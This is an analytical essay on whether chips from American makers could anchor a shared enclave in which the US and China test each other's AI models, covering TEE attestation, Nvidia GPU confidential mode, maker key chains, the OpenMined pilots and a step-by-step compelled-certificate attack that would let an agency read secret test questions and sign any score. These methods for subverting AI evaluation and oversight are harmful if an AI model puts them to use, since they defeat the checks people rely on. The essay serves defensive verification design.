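# Hardware roots of trust for shared AI verification enclaves between rival states

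## What a shared verification enclave asks of its hardware

A shared verification enclave is a sealed computing environment that runs one state's tests on another state's AI model and releases only an agreed result. It is a proposed answer to a common problem with treaties, which is that each side wants to check something the other keeps secret. In AI, both the model's weights and the tests need protection. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. The tests must stay hidden because a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass them. An enclave would keep both secret by running the tests inside a machine that neither side can look into. Whether it does so depends on its chip, and the chips that can do this for large AI models come mainly from American companies.

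### A worked case

Suppose a US company (the model owner) has a new model, and a Chinese state institute (the evaluator) wants to know whether the model could help somebody build a biological weapon. The institute has written 500 test questions and shown them to nobody. One machine will run the questions through the model and release a score from 0 to 500.

The host is whoever controls the building and has physical access to the machine. The maker is the company that designed the chip and certifies its keys, together with the government that can compel that company. We assume at first that the host is the US company, with the machine in a data centre in the United States, and that the maker is also American.

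On an ordinary computer, the operator can read everything in memory, so the host would simply copy the questions. The verification machine therefore needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates code and data from the operator and can prove what code is loaded. Large models run on AI accelerators as well as a central processor, so the accelerator needs a TEE too. Nvidia's recent server chips offer one in their confidential mode.

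Both sides first agree on the software, which consists of an operating system, the code that runs the model, and the program that grades the answers. Each side reads the source and compiles it independently to check that both get the same file, bit for bit. The host then loads that file. The machine contains nothing secret at this point, because the weights and the questions are still outside it, each encrypted under a key that only its owner has.

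As the machine starts, it measures what it is about to run. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of loaded code, a fingerprint of a few hundred bits, and nobody can feasibly write different code with the same fingerprint. One common scheme folds each piece of software into a running value:

R(new) = H( R(old), H(next piece of code) )

where H is the hash function. The final value depends on every piece and on the order in which the machine loaded them. Each layer of software gets its fingerprint from the layer beneath it, and the lowest layer has nothing beneath it. That layer consists of circuitry and a secret key inside the chip, and both parties have to take it as given. It is the hardware root of trust, on which every later security claim about the machine rests.

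Next comes attestation, the step at which the two parties learn what the machine is running. Each of them sends it a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The software inside the enclave creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself. The chip then signs a report with its attestation key, a secret key tied to that one chip:

report = Sign( measurement, firmware version and settings, random number, enclave's public key )

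The parties check the signature against the maker's certificate chain, which ends in a key the maker controls. They also compare the measurement with the value they computed for the agreed software. If both checks pass and the chip is sound, the agreed program holds the private key for that public key.

The company now encrypts the key to its weights with the enclave's public key and sends it to the enclave, and the institute does the same with the key to its questions. Either party could have withdrawn without loss before this step, but neither can take its secret back afterward, so the decision to release the keys depends entirely on the signature on that report.

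During the run, the enclave decrypts both files, the model answers 500 questions and the grading program marks the answers. The host sees encrypted memory, the power draw and the running time.

The enclave then outputs the score, a hash of the weights and a hash of the question set, all under its signature. The hash of the weights is included because the company might have brought a less dangerous model than the one it deploys. The enclave can establish only that the weights with this hash scored, say, 212. Confirming that the company deploys those same weights requires other checks outside the machine.

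A narrow output also protects the weights from the evaluator, who might otherwise hide code in the grading program to smuggle them out. A whole number from 0 to 500 carries at most log₂(501) bits, or about 9, while a model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each holds 8 trillion bits. Detailed marks for every question would leak more, as would many runs or a running time that varies with the weights, so the parties also have to fix the level of detail, the number of runs and the running time in advance.

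Finally, the enclave erases its keys and memory and shuts down. Nobody can observe this directly. The parties know the measured software contained the instruction to erase, but they have to assume the chip carried it out.

### Secrecy of the inputs, honesty of the score

The parties need two guarantees from all this: that the weights and the questions stay secret, and that the score is honest.

If the weights leak, the company loses its most valuable asset, the US government loses control over who runs a model that may be able to help with a biological weapon, and no later agreement can undo either loss. If the Chinese institute's 500 questions leak, the company can train its next model on them, which makes the test useless, and American readers learn what Chinese specialists know about such weapons and what worries them. The model's answers need the same protection, because a good answer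 to one of these questions is itself dangerous.

A falsely low score would lead the evaluator and anyone else relying on the agreement to treat a dangerous model as harmless, while a falsely high score would lead to a false accusation against the company. Even if the hardware works correctly, the evaluation achieves nothing if either side can plausibly claim that somebody rigged the chip, because that side can then dismiss any score it dislikes.

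Adding machines affects the two guarantees differently, which matters for the choice of hardware. Suppose the parties distrust the score and repeat the test on a second machine with another maker's chip. A false score now goes unnoticed only if both chips are compromised. But both machines have held the weights, so the weights are at risk if either chip is compromised. If each chip independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, then with one machine the risk of an undetected false score and the risk to the weights are both 10%. With two, the risk of an undetected false score falls to at most 1%, while the risk to the weights rises to 19%. The figures are invented, but the direction of each change is general.

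Both guarantees also depend on the same signature. Someone who can use the attestation key, or certify a false one, doesn't need a flaw in the chip. On an ordinary computer, they can write a report containing the expected measurement and their own public key, then sign it. The report passes every check, so the parties send the attacker the keys to the weights and the questions. The attacker can then read both and sign any score. The people best placed to do this work for the chip's maker. In the worked case, the Chinese institute would therefore rely on an American chip in an American building for accurate results about an American model.

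### What the OpenMined pilots tested

A version of this procedure has been tried between organisations that had no particular reason to fear each other. OpenMined is a nonprofit that writes PySyft, a program for computing on data without the owner handing it over. In 2024 it ran a pilot with staff of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, and of the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), a government body that tests AI models. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this was the first practical test of Nvidia's H100 enclave for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

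Anthropic was the model owner and the institute was the evaluator, but neither used secret material. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's tests. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on an Nvidia H100 accelerator and an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, which isolates a whole virtual machine from its operator.

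Each party kept its files on its own server, alongside mock versions. A researcher used the mock files to write the evaluation code, then submitted it with rules on its permitted inputs, outputs and running conditions. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code. The encrypted files went to the enclave only after both had signed. The enclave ran the job, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

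Writing and approving the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. Moving the files, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Citing earlier work, Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the accelerator's enclave at under 5%, and they conclude that the human part is the bottleneck. That seems right for friendly organisations. Two rival governments would presumably want much longer than half an hour to read each other's code and reach agreement.

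The pilot was not meant to test the attestation, and it does not resolve whether rival states could trust the hardware. Every company in the attestation chain (AMD, Nvidia and Microsoft) was American, which was not a problem for Anthropic or the British government. Trask and colleagues argue that the parties need not trust the cloud provider, because attestation covers the integrity of the enclave. Microsoft and Nvidia ran the services that checked the attestation reports in the pilot, but anybody could run such a service. A Chinese institute could therefore run its own instead of depending on Microsoft's, but it would still be checking signatures made by American chips, and the pilot's own threat model places the root of trust in the hardware.

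Other gaps are about engineering. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which the developer of an unreleased model would want to hide. GPT-2 is also tiny, while a leading model needs many accelerators working together. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of traffic between accelerators could leak information about the model.

In a later test with real secrets, Google DeepMind let two outside evaluators examine Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model, inside enclaves on Google's own cloud, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used unreleased prompts of its own. OpenMined reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google DeepMind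 could not see the prompts or the responses. OpenMined is describing its own software, but the set-up is close to the worked case because Google both owned the model and ran the machines that held the evaluators' prompts. However, Singapore is not a rival of Google's, and if Google had read the prompts, the loss would have been a spoiled benchmark. NIST, the US government's standards agency, has also started a collaboration with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

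### Where the US-China talks stand

He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, led a first US-China dialogue on AI in September 2026, and the two sides set the next one for 27 November, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In text published in September, both governments said they will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

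Bessent came closest to the subject on 10 November, the week before the Shenzhen summit, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The countries could do this without a shared machine, since each could keep testing its own models at home. In the reported remarks, he proposed neither an enclave nor letting either country test the other's models.

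### Whose hardware

Any government that did propose one would have to name a chip. There are five candidates.

- A US maker. The products exist, and the 2024 pilot ran on them. China would have to believe that neither the maker nor Washington would ever use the keys or the design against it.
- A Chinese maker. This turns the fear around, and is probably the harder sell, because the US company would be putting its weights into a machine whose maker answers to Beijing, and nobody can call back leaked weights.
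- A maker in a third country. Neither rival would hold the keys. Each would have to be confident that the third country could withstand pressure, bribery and hacking by the other.
- A joint design. Engineers from both countries could inspect every part of the plan. Somebody still has to manufacture the chip, and the finished chip may differ from the plan.
- Each side's own device. Neither side relies on a chip that the other built. The trouble is that the weights and the questions have to meet somewhere, and wherever they meet, at least one party's secret sits in a device that it did not make, unless the design keeps that secret hidden by some other means, such as computing on encrypted data.

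## How a confidential GPU protects a model

In practice, the American option is an Nvidia GPU paired with an Intel or AMD processor. Nvidia introduced its confidential mode with the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell (the B200 and B300). In the worked case, a single chip runs the test and signs the report, but on a real machine two chips, usually from different companies, share that job, and the weights pass through both.

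### From an encrypted file to GPU memory

The central processor provides the first layer of protection by starting a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key unique to that machine. The host's administrators see only ciphertext in that memory. Intel's technology for this is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The agreed software runs inside the virtual machine, along with the Nvidia driver that controls the GPU.

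The GPU starts up separately, runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, and raises a firewall that blocks the host from most of its memory and control registers. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the next steps from a study of H100s at IBM Research and Ohio State University. The driver and the GPU establish a shared secret through a standard handshake called SPDM, then derive 44 session keys from that secret. Thirty-two protect bulk copying, with separate keys for each direction, and the other 12 protect commands, small transfers and error reports.

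Software in the virtual machine then checks the GPU's own attestation report, which traces back to a key that Nvidia fixed in the chip during manufacture. The driver accepts no work until a "ready" flag is on. According to Nvidia's August 2025 release notes (Nvidia, 2025), either the company's attestation software or the user can switch the flag on, so the flag alone doesn't prove that the GPU passed the check. The two parties have to read the code that sets it, along with the rest of the agreed software.

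Once the checks pass, the model owner sends the key to the weights, and the program decrypts the file inside the virtual machine's private memory. The GPU can't access that memory, so the driver encrypts the weights again under a session key and places them in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can also read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, confirms that nobody has altered it, decrypts it, and writes the weights to a protected region that can cover about 90% of its memory. A counter that advances with every transfer stops the host from replaying old ciphertext. The evaluator's questions reach the GPU in the same way.

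The weights are unencrypted inside the protected region because the GPU has to compute with them. The firewall blocks reads from outside. Once one of the GPU's computing units accesses the protected region, the hardware also bars that unit from unprotected memory, so it can't copy the weights out. Anything that leaves the region goes through encryption and the staging buffer again.

Afterwards, the driver sends signed commands to overwrite the memory. When the GPU resets, it deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before anything outside the GPU can access that memory again.

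Four components inside the GPU divide this work:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the signatures on the firmware that the next processor will run.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU, negotiates the session keys with the driver and receives its commands.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) exists specifically for confidential mode. It checks signed commands and erases memory. According to Nvidia's patents it also sets up the protected region and produces the attestation report.
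- The copy engine moves data, encrypting whatever leaves the protected region and decrypting whatever enters it.

Some systems add a chip from Microchip, another American company, which checks the FSP's firmware as well.

### Why the GPU needs a second chip

A GPU cannot protect a model alone because the driver, the grading code and the program that loads the weights all run on the central processor, and the driver holds the same session keys as the GPU. If the host could read the processor's memory, it could take the weights before the driver encrypts them, or take the keys and decrypt everything in the staging buffer. The GPU could not prevent or detect this. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, preferably SEV-SNP, which also guards against tampering with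 memory.

Security therefore depends on at least two makers, which is worse than depending on one because either maker's chip could expose the weights or falsify the score. Both chips hold the weights in readable form at some point. The GPU also produces the answers, and the processor runs the program that marks them. At the earlier invented figure of 10% risk per chip, the weights and the score are each at 19% risk. A second maker's chip inside the same machine does not help expose a false score the way a second machine does.

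The companies' nationality probably matters more to the Chinese institute than their number. Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Microchip are all American, so the US government can compel all of them.

Nvidia is also beginning to supply both the GPU and the processor. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 of its Rubin GPUs and 36 of its own Vera processors in one security domain. Some of the new systems still use Intel processors. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing company, lists a smaller Rubin machine with eight GPUs and two Intel Xeon processors.

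One could instead leave out the GPU. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 2 models entirely on Intel processors with TEEs, which reduced throughput by less than 10%. This removes Nvidia from the chain. The processor also encrypts its main memory, while Nvidia's largest chips apparently don't encrypt theirs. But the largest model they tested, with 70 billion parameters, needed two processors and was slower than the 200 milliseconds per word that the team treated as acceptable. Slow answers could be acceptable for an evaluation of 500 questions, but a model with a trillion parameters would be much harder to run this way, and the team did not test one.

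### What outsiders could inspect

Nobody outside Nvidia can read most of the code in the system described above. Gu and colleagues had the source code of the GPU's kernel drivers, the part of the driver software closest to the hardware. The rest of the driver software was closed, as was the firmware on all four components of the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, describes the method as inferring the unknown from the known. The team compared the open code with Nvidia's patents, modified the open drivers to record their traffic with the GPU, and replaced a public encryption library with its own version to log every call from Nvidia's closed software.

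Some of the protections worked well. Gu and colleagues scanned the whole 16-megabyte space of control registers on two H100s, one in normal mode and one in confidential mode. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, as they should with a working firewall. But 1,042 locations still returned values. Nvidia publishes no full description of its registers, so the team could only ask the company what those locations are for.

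The data was encrypted, but its metadata often was not. Command queue headers are unencrypted in the staging buffer, and researchers found a way to locate them in memory and infer some command types with high accuracy. A host can also learn something about a transfer's size by timing it. Across 4,394 small transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took visibly longer than those of 256 bytes or fewer. Neither leak exposes weights or questions, but both make it more important to fix the running time and number of runs in advance.

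The host might be able to forge the report that an erasure is complete. SEC2 can decrypt but cannot encrypt, and the signals it sends when it finishes a job are unprotected. The host can't forge the command to erase, because the driver signs it. Gu and colleagues call forged completion reports a possible risk but did not demonstrate an attack, and the wipe at reset would presumably still take place.

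Other parts of the account are educated guesses. The team could not find out how SEC2 receives its firmware. Nvidia's patents describe SEC2 as responsible for the attestation report, but a company presentation names the FSP instead. Most importantly, the team had to guess how the closed part of the driver protects an ordinary AI program, which matters because the weights take that route. The team could see which keys the software fetched and inferred that the copy engine uses them to encrypt the data.

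Later performance tests support this inference. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, copied 8.25 gibibytes out of a GPU and counted 17,505 calls to the decryption routine on the processor, which together handled slightly more than that amount. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that disabling the processor's hardware support for encryption cut transfer speed from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second. The data is evidently encrypted during transfer, but neither test can rule out a second copy of the keys or a hidden way around the firewall.

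Two rival states sharing an enclave can compile the agreed software themselves, but the GPU's firmware arrives as binaries signed by Nvidia. The signature lets them confirm that the firmware is what Nvidia intended to ship, but it doesn't show them what the firmware does. This limitation matters more to rival states than to cloud customers.

### Hopper compared with Blackwell

Sources disagree on whether the GPU encrypts its own memory. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights are always encrypted, even in GPU memory. But their list of what the system encrypts includes only the link to the processor, the command channel and the links between GPUs, not memory. They also state that they did not audit any security property. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 relies on its firewall alone to protect its memory. The H100's chip and its 80 gigabytes of memory share a single package, according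 to Nvidia, and the design depends on nobody opening the package and probing the wiring inside.

In its release notes, Nvidia states that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic to its memory, which lies outside the chip's package. It makes no such statement there about Hopper or the B200. Yin and Wang describe the B300's memory as unencrypted, but they cite earlier work on the H100 for this. Most likely, all the large data-centre chips keep weights and questions unencrypted in memory. That is a reasonable choice for a cloud customer who fears a curious administrator, but the host in the worked case has physical possession of the machine and possibly the help of a government laboratory.

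A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and eight H100s hold 640. Testing a leading model therefore requires several large GPUs, with the weights and intermediate results travelling between them over Nvidia's NVLink connections. Hopper has a mode that gives eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one virtual machine, but it leaves the NVLink traffic unencrypted. A reply in the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* on Nvidia's developer forum confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic. The reply adds that NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to obtain equipment that can read it, but that is little protection against a state.

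Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware, but the feature arrived late. In August 2025 Nvidia still limited each confidential virtual machine on the B200 to one GPU, a limit it called temporary. By mid-2026 Asad and Grunseid were running confidential workloads on eight B200s at once. According to a forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the encryption runs at or near full speed, but Asad and Grunseid measured a bandwidth loss of 11% to 18% on direct copies between GPUs.

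### The switches in a B300 system

Encrypting the links still leaves a gap in the attestation. The eight GPUs in a B300 server communicate through shared switches, and the operator can divide them into groups of one, two, four or eight for different customers. The program that sets up these groups, Fabric Manager, runs on the host, outside every customer's virtual machine.

Yin and Wang, of the confidential-computing company Phala, tested such groups and found that two customers with two GPUs each could see only their own GPUs. Inside a group, data moved between GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second. A customer could verify the processor's attestation, each GPU's report and its confidential mode, and could see whether the connections were healthy. But the customer could not tie the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the switches' routing tables to any attestation evidence. The customer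 therefore has to trust the host, which controls where the traffic can go.

They describe a missing check and do not report an attack. If the encryption between GPUs works, a host that misroutes traffic should get only ciphertext. But the protection then depends entirely on that encryption, which is also closed to inspection. The parties could reserve all eight GPUs so that no other customer shares the switches, but the host would still program the switches. Hopper has the opposite weakness, since its eight-GPU mode does not encrypt the links but, according to Nvidia, includes the switches' configuration in the attestation.

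Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing tables and moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can produce attestation. Until something like this exists, a single GPU gives a clearer guarantee, but only for models that fit on one GPU.

### The cost in speed

Confidential mode barely slows computation. Yin and Wang found that a standard matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. But moving data between the processor and the GPU became much slower, with a single program's transfer rate falling from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Software that makes many small transfers slows down the most.

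This explains why published slowdowns range from about 1% to nearly 40%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), also included in the table, reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as percentages of the confidential speed. As percentages of normal speed, which the other rows use, the drops are 15.0% and 17.5%.

| Model | Hardware | Workload | Loss of throughput | Source |
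|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 10 requests per second | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 5 requests per second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | B300 | Light load, 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% | Yin and Wang |
| Qwen3.6-27B | B300 | Text generation | 13.0% | Yin and Wang |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | B300 | Text generation | 27.6% | Yin and Wang |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 B200 | 64 requests at once, standard software | 38.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
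| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 4 B200s | Long answers, tuned software | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 8 B200s | Long answers, tuned software | 2.8% and 3.6% (two tests) | Asad and Grunseid |
| In-house models | 8 B200s | Training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The rows show how much software affects performance. Changing one scheduling option recovered 57% of the loss in one of Yin and Wang's tests. Loading GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds with the default method and 8.4 seconds with one designed for confidential mode. The rows cannot be used to rank the chips, because the models, software and loads all differ, and most of the B300 figures come from single runs.

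I don't expect speed to matter much for a verification enclave, because a one-off test of 500 questions can run 40% slower without harm. At the default rate, a terabyte of weights would load in about an hour and a quarter. Standard software may be the better choice, since every patch that speeds up the system adds code for two suspicious governments to read.

### Who else makes one

Buyers have little choice. When Chrapek and colleagues listed the TEEs widely available from cloud companies, the only GPU they included was Nvidia's. For central processors, they chose only from Intel and AMD. The British company Arm also designs TEEs, but for central processors. Gu and colleagues cite research on confidential computing for other accelerators, including the IPU, a chip from the British company Graphcore, but this is research rather than a product that two governments could buy.

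No company outside the United States and China appears to sell a confidential accelerator for large models. A lesser-known maker may have one that researchers have not examined, but an unexamined chip would do little to reassure either side. A third country that wanted to supply the hardware would probably have to develop it first. Using China's own accelerators would require Washington to accept them.

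## Who holds the keys behind an attestation

In the worked case, the Chinese institute can check the signatures on an attestation report with an ordinary laptop. A valid signature proves that somebody used the right key, but not that the key was inside a chip or that the chip had the only copy. A machine with an Nvidia GPU has two chains of keys to follow, one for the GPU and one for the Intel or AMD processor.

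### From the chip to the root certificate

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular chip or company. In a certificate chain, each key signs the next key's certificate, starting from a root certificate that the maker signs with its own key.

Intel's chain begins with a secret called the root provisioning key. According to older Intel documentation described in heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Intel generates one for each processor, burns it into fuses in the chip and keeps a copy in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. Intel no longer publishes documentation on the key. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, part of the manual for a confidential-computing product, explains that Intel keeps the copy to support remote attestation.

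A second secret, the root seal key, protects data that programs save on the machine. Intel says that it burns this key into the processor and then removes all traces of it from its own systems. Outsiders cannot check that claim, so they have to trust Intel. *SinClave* (2023) states instead that the processor generates the key itself and that Intel never knows it.

The processor derives its provisioning certification key (PCK) from the first secret and the identity of whoever signed the program requesting the key, so a program not signed by Intel gets a different, useless key. Intel's program uses the PCK to certify an attestation key, which a second program, the quoting enclave, generates and keeps private. Both programs run in SGX, an older Intel TEE that isolates single programs instead of whole virtual machines.

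TDX, the newer technology, still depends on these programs. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence on a machine with an H100. The processor attaches an authentication code to its measurements. The quoting enclave then checks the code and issues a signed report that outsiders can verify. In this design, the same report includes the GPU's evidence.

Intel signs each PCK certificate with the key of an intermediate authority, and signs that authority's certificate with its root key. The PCK certificate is valid for about 7 years, the intermediate certificate for about 15, and the root certificate until the end of 2049 (Intel, 2020).

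Machines with more than one processor, including many eight-GPU servers, create their keys later. Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components* explains that the processors generate shared platform keys at first boot and encrypt them for a registration service that Intel runs. The service checks that the processors are genuine, then derives the PCK's public half from the platform keys. The machine derives the private half from the same keys, so the service apparently could too. With direct registration, Intel stores the encrypted platform keys. With indirect registration, it keeps them only long enough to issue the certificate, which it marks accordingly. Indirect registration is clearly better for rival states, but they would again have to trust that Intel had deleted the keys.

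AMD's equivalent is the chip endorsement key. According to Morphisms' *Cryptographic Keys*, the processor derives it from secrets that AMD stores in the fuses and from the firmware version, so each security update produces a new key. An AMD signing key certifies the chip's key, and AMD's root key certifies the signing key. Software documentation on Docs.rs describes the root key as offline and the signing key as online.

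It is less clear whether AMD keeps the chip's secrets. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) allows certificates for new firmware levels to be fetched in advance. AMD can evidently calculate a chip's public key before the chip has used it, which suggests that it retains either the secrets or something derived from them. Alternatively, it could have calculated a stock of public keys in the factory.

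Nvidia's certificate chain starts from the device identity key, which is fixed in the GPU during manufacture. Gu and colleagues report, from Nvidia's patents, that only the GPU's Secure Processor can read this key. Other components of the GPU therefore can't read it, but this doesn't rule out Nvidia keeping a copy. At each start, the GPU measures its security fuses and uses the measurements to derive an attestation key, which signs the report. The device identity key certifies the attestation key, and Nvidia's provisioner key certifies the device identity key. Certificates for the GPU model and the root bring the chain to five. The driver supplies the last three, and somebody could have tampered with it, so the checking program replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy.

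### The makers' online services

The institute also needs to know which firmware is acceptable and whether the maker has revoked any certificates. Intel's Provisioning Certification Service supplies the certificates, the revocation lists and signed data on which security levels are current. AMD's Key Distribution Service supplies a revocation list and certificates, each for one physical processor at one firmware level. A party can download all of this beforehand.

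Nvidia's attestation requires more contact with the manufacturer. The checking program queries one Nvidia service to see whether the certificates in the chain are still valid, and gets a file of approved measurements from another. It compares the 64 measurement records in the GPU's report with the approved values, and the GPU fails if any record doesn't match.

Nvidia also offers a hosted attestation service, which does the whole check and returns a signed verdict. This is convenient for a cloud customer but a poor choice for rival states, because whoever runs the service can approve a false report without any chip's key. Even if the institute ran the checking program itself, its certificate queries could show Nvidia which GPU it was checking and when, and Nvidia could answer the institute differently from everyone else.

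### Five powers

A maker's control over attestation consists of five separate powers, and the damage its holder could do differs for each.

| Power | Fake a report? | Read secrets? | Shut the enclave down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own secret | Yes, for that chip | Only by impersonating the chip | No |
| Root certificate key | Yes, for any chip, real or invented | Only by impersonating a chip | Yes, by revoking the intermediate certificates |
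| Firmware-signing key | Yes, if the host loads the false firmware | Yes, from inside the real machine | Yes, if the host loads firmware that disables it |
| List of approved measurements | Not alone | Not alone | Yes, by removing the firmware in use |
| Revocation list | No | No | Yes, by revoking the chip's certificate |

"Shutting down" mostly means making the other party's checks fail, so that party never releases its secret. Revoking a certificate does nothing to a machine that already has the weights and the questions.

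Someone who knows a chip's provisioning secret can impersonate the chip and receive whatever the parties send, but only if they do so before the parties release their secrets. They cannot use the provisioning secret to read the memory of an enclave already running on the real chip. People other than the chip's maker can also obtain this secret, as a researcher did by extracting it from a discontinued Intel Celeron.

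The firmware-signing key is more dangerous because it works on genuine hardware. Someone able to sign programs as Intel could write one that obtains the processor's PCK and sends it to the host. On an Nvidia GPU, malicious firmware could open the firewall that protects the weights. Malicious firmware should produce a different measurement, so the attacker would also have to get that measurement onto the approved list or replace the measuring code.

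Whoever controls the list of approved measurements could do harm without any new firmware, by re-approving an old version with a known flaw that the host could then exploit. Intel's list and processor certificates trace back to the same root key, while Nvidia's files of approved measurements have their own root certificate.

This would matter less if different parties held the five powers. Today, each maker holds all five for its own chips, and one government can compel the whole company. Using chips from a Chinese maker such as Hygon would put Beijing in the same position.

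### A certificate for a key that was never in a chip

If a US intelligence agency wanted to read the Chinese institute's 500 questions and could order Intel to cooperate and keep quiet, it wouldn't have to break into or alter a processor.

1. The agency generates a key pair on an ordinary computer.
2. Intel signs a PCK certificate for the public key, with the usual details: an identifying number for the processor, a code for its model and a current security level.
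3. The institute sends its random number. The agency writes a report containing that number, the expected measurement of the agreed software and a public key of its own. It uses the newly certified key to complete the chain of signatures.
4. The institute checks the report. The chain leads to Intel's genuine root certificate, no revocation list includes the new certificate, the measurement matches the one the institute calculated, and the random number is fresh.
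5. The institute encrypts the key to its questions with the agency's public key and sends it.

The agency can now read the questions and sign any score from 0 to 500. If the US company doesn't know about the plan, it sees the same valid report and also sends the key that decrypts its weights.

Nvidia doesn't have to cooperate, because the agency's software can connect to a genuine H100 in confidential mode and pass on the GPU's accurate attestation report. The GPU then encrypts its traffic for the agency's software.

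The institute would see what it sees in an honest run. The processor's number would be unfamiliar, but so would any new machine's. The institute could notice a discrepancy only if the agency reused the number of a machine whose earlier certificate the institute had kept, because the same processor would then appear to have two different keys at the same security level. On a single-processor machine, the agency could avoid this if Intel gave it the stored copy of that processor's secret, because it could then calculate the real PCK and use the real certificate.

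*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists the assumptions behind current TEEs, including that nobody, not even the manufacturer, knows the chip's root secret. If heise online and Sharemind are right that Intel stores copies of the secret behind its attestation, the assumption is false for that secret. But compelled certification would work even if the assumption were true, because the false key has no connection to any chip.

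It is unclear how far American courts would let the government go in forcing a company to sign software. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write special software for a locked iPhone, which Apple would have had to sign. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. A rival state would be unwise to assume that another company would refuse such an order, or that it would learn of the order.

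If an honest test produced a score Beijing disliked, Beijing could also allege that Intel had certified a false key, and Intel could not prove that it hadn't.

### Other ways to hold the keys

The parties could take some of the powers away from the maker. The table assumes that they use each arrangement by itself.

| Arrangement | Takes from the maker | Leaves with the maker | Support in today's chips |
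|---|---|---|---|
| Offline checking | Approved measurements and revocation, once the parties have saved copies | Chip's secret, root key, firmware key | Intel and AMD; Nvidia only in part |
| Witnessed registration of each chip's public key | Root key and revocation, after the ceremony | Chip's secret if the maker has a copy, firmware key, approved measurements | Possible with modified checking software |
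| Keys installed by the owner | Chip's secret, root key, revocation | Firmware key, approved measurements | No replacement for the maker's key |
| Treaty certificate authority | Root key, approved measurements, revocation | Chip's secret, firmware key | Possible as an extra layer of software |
| Threshold signing | Root key, approved measurements and revocation; the firmware key only in new chips | Chip's secret | Needs no special support for certificates and lists |

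Offline checking is the easiest to adopt. Intel's original attestation scheme, EPID, required each user to send the report to Intel for a verdict. Sharemind explains that the newer scheme lets users download the certificates occasionally and check reports themselves. Intel designed it partly for organisations that don't want to leave trust decisions to somebody else. But saved revocation lists go out of date, so the institute might miss a warning about a stolen key. For a single test, it could download the lists the day before. Nvidia's files of approved measurements are also easy to save, but the standard check looks up revocation online, so the two states would have to write their own rule for that step.

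Offline checking does not protect against the compelled certificate, which would pass on a laptop with no internet connection. A more direct defense is a ceremony in which representatives of both states watch the machine start, obtain a report from it and record its public key. They would accept only that key afterward, so the agency would gain nothing from a certificate for any other key.

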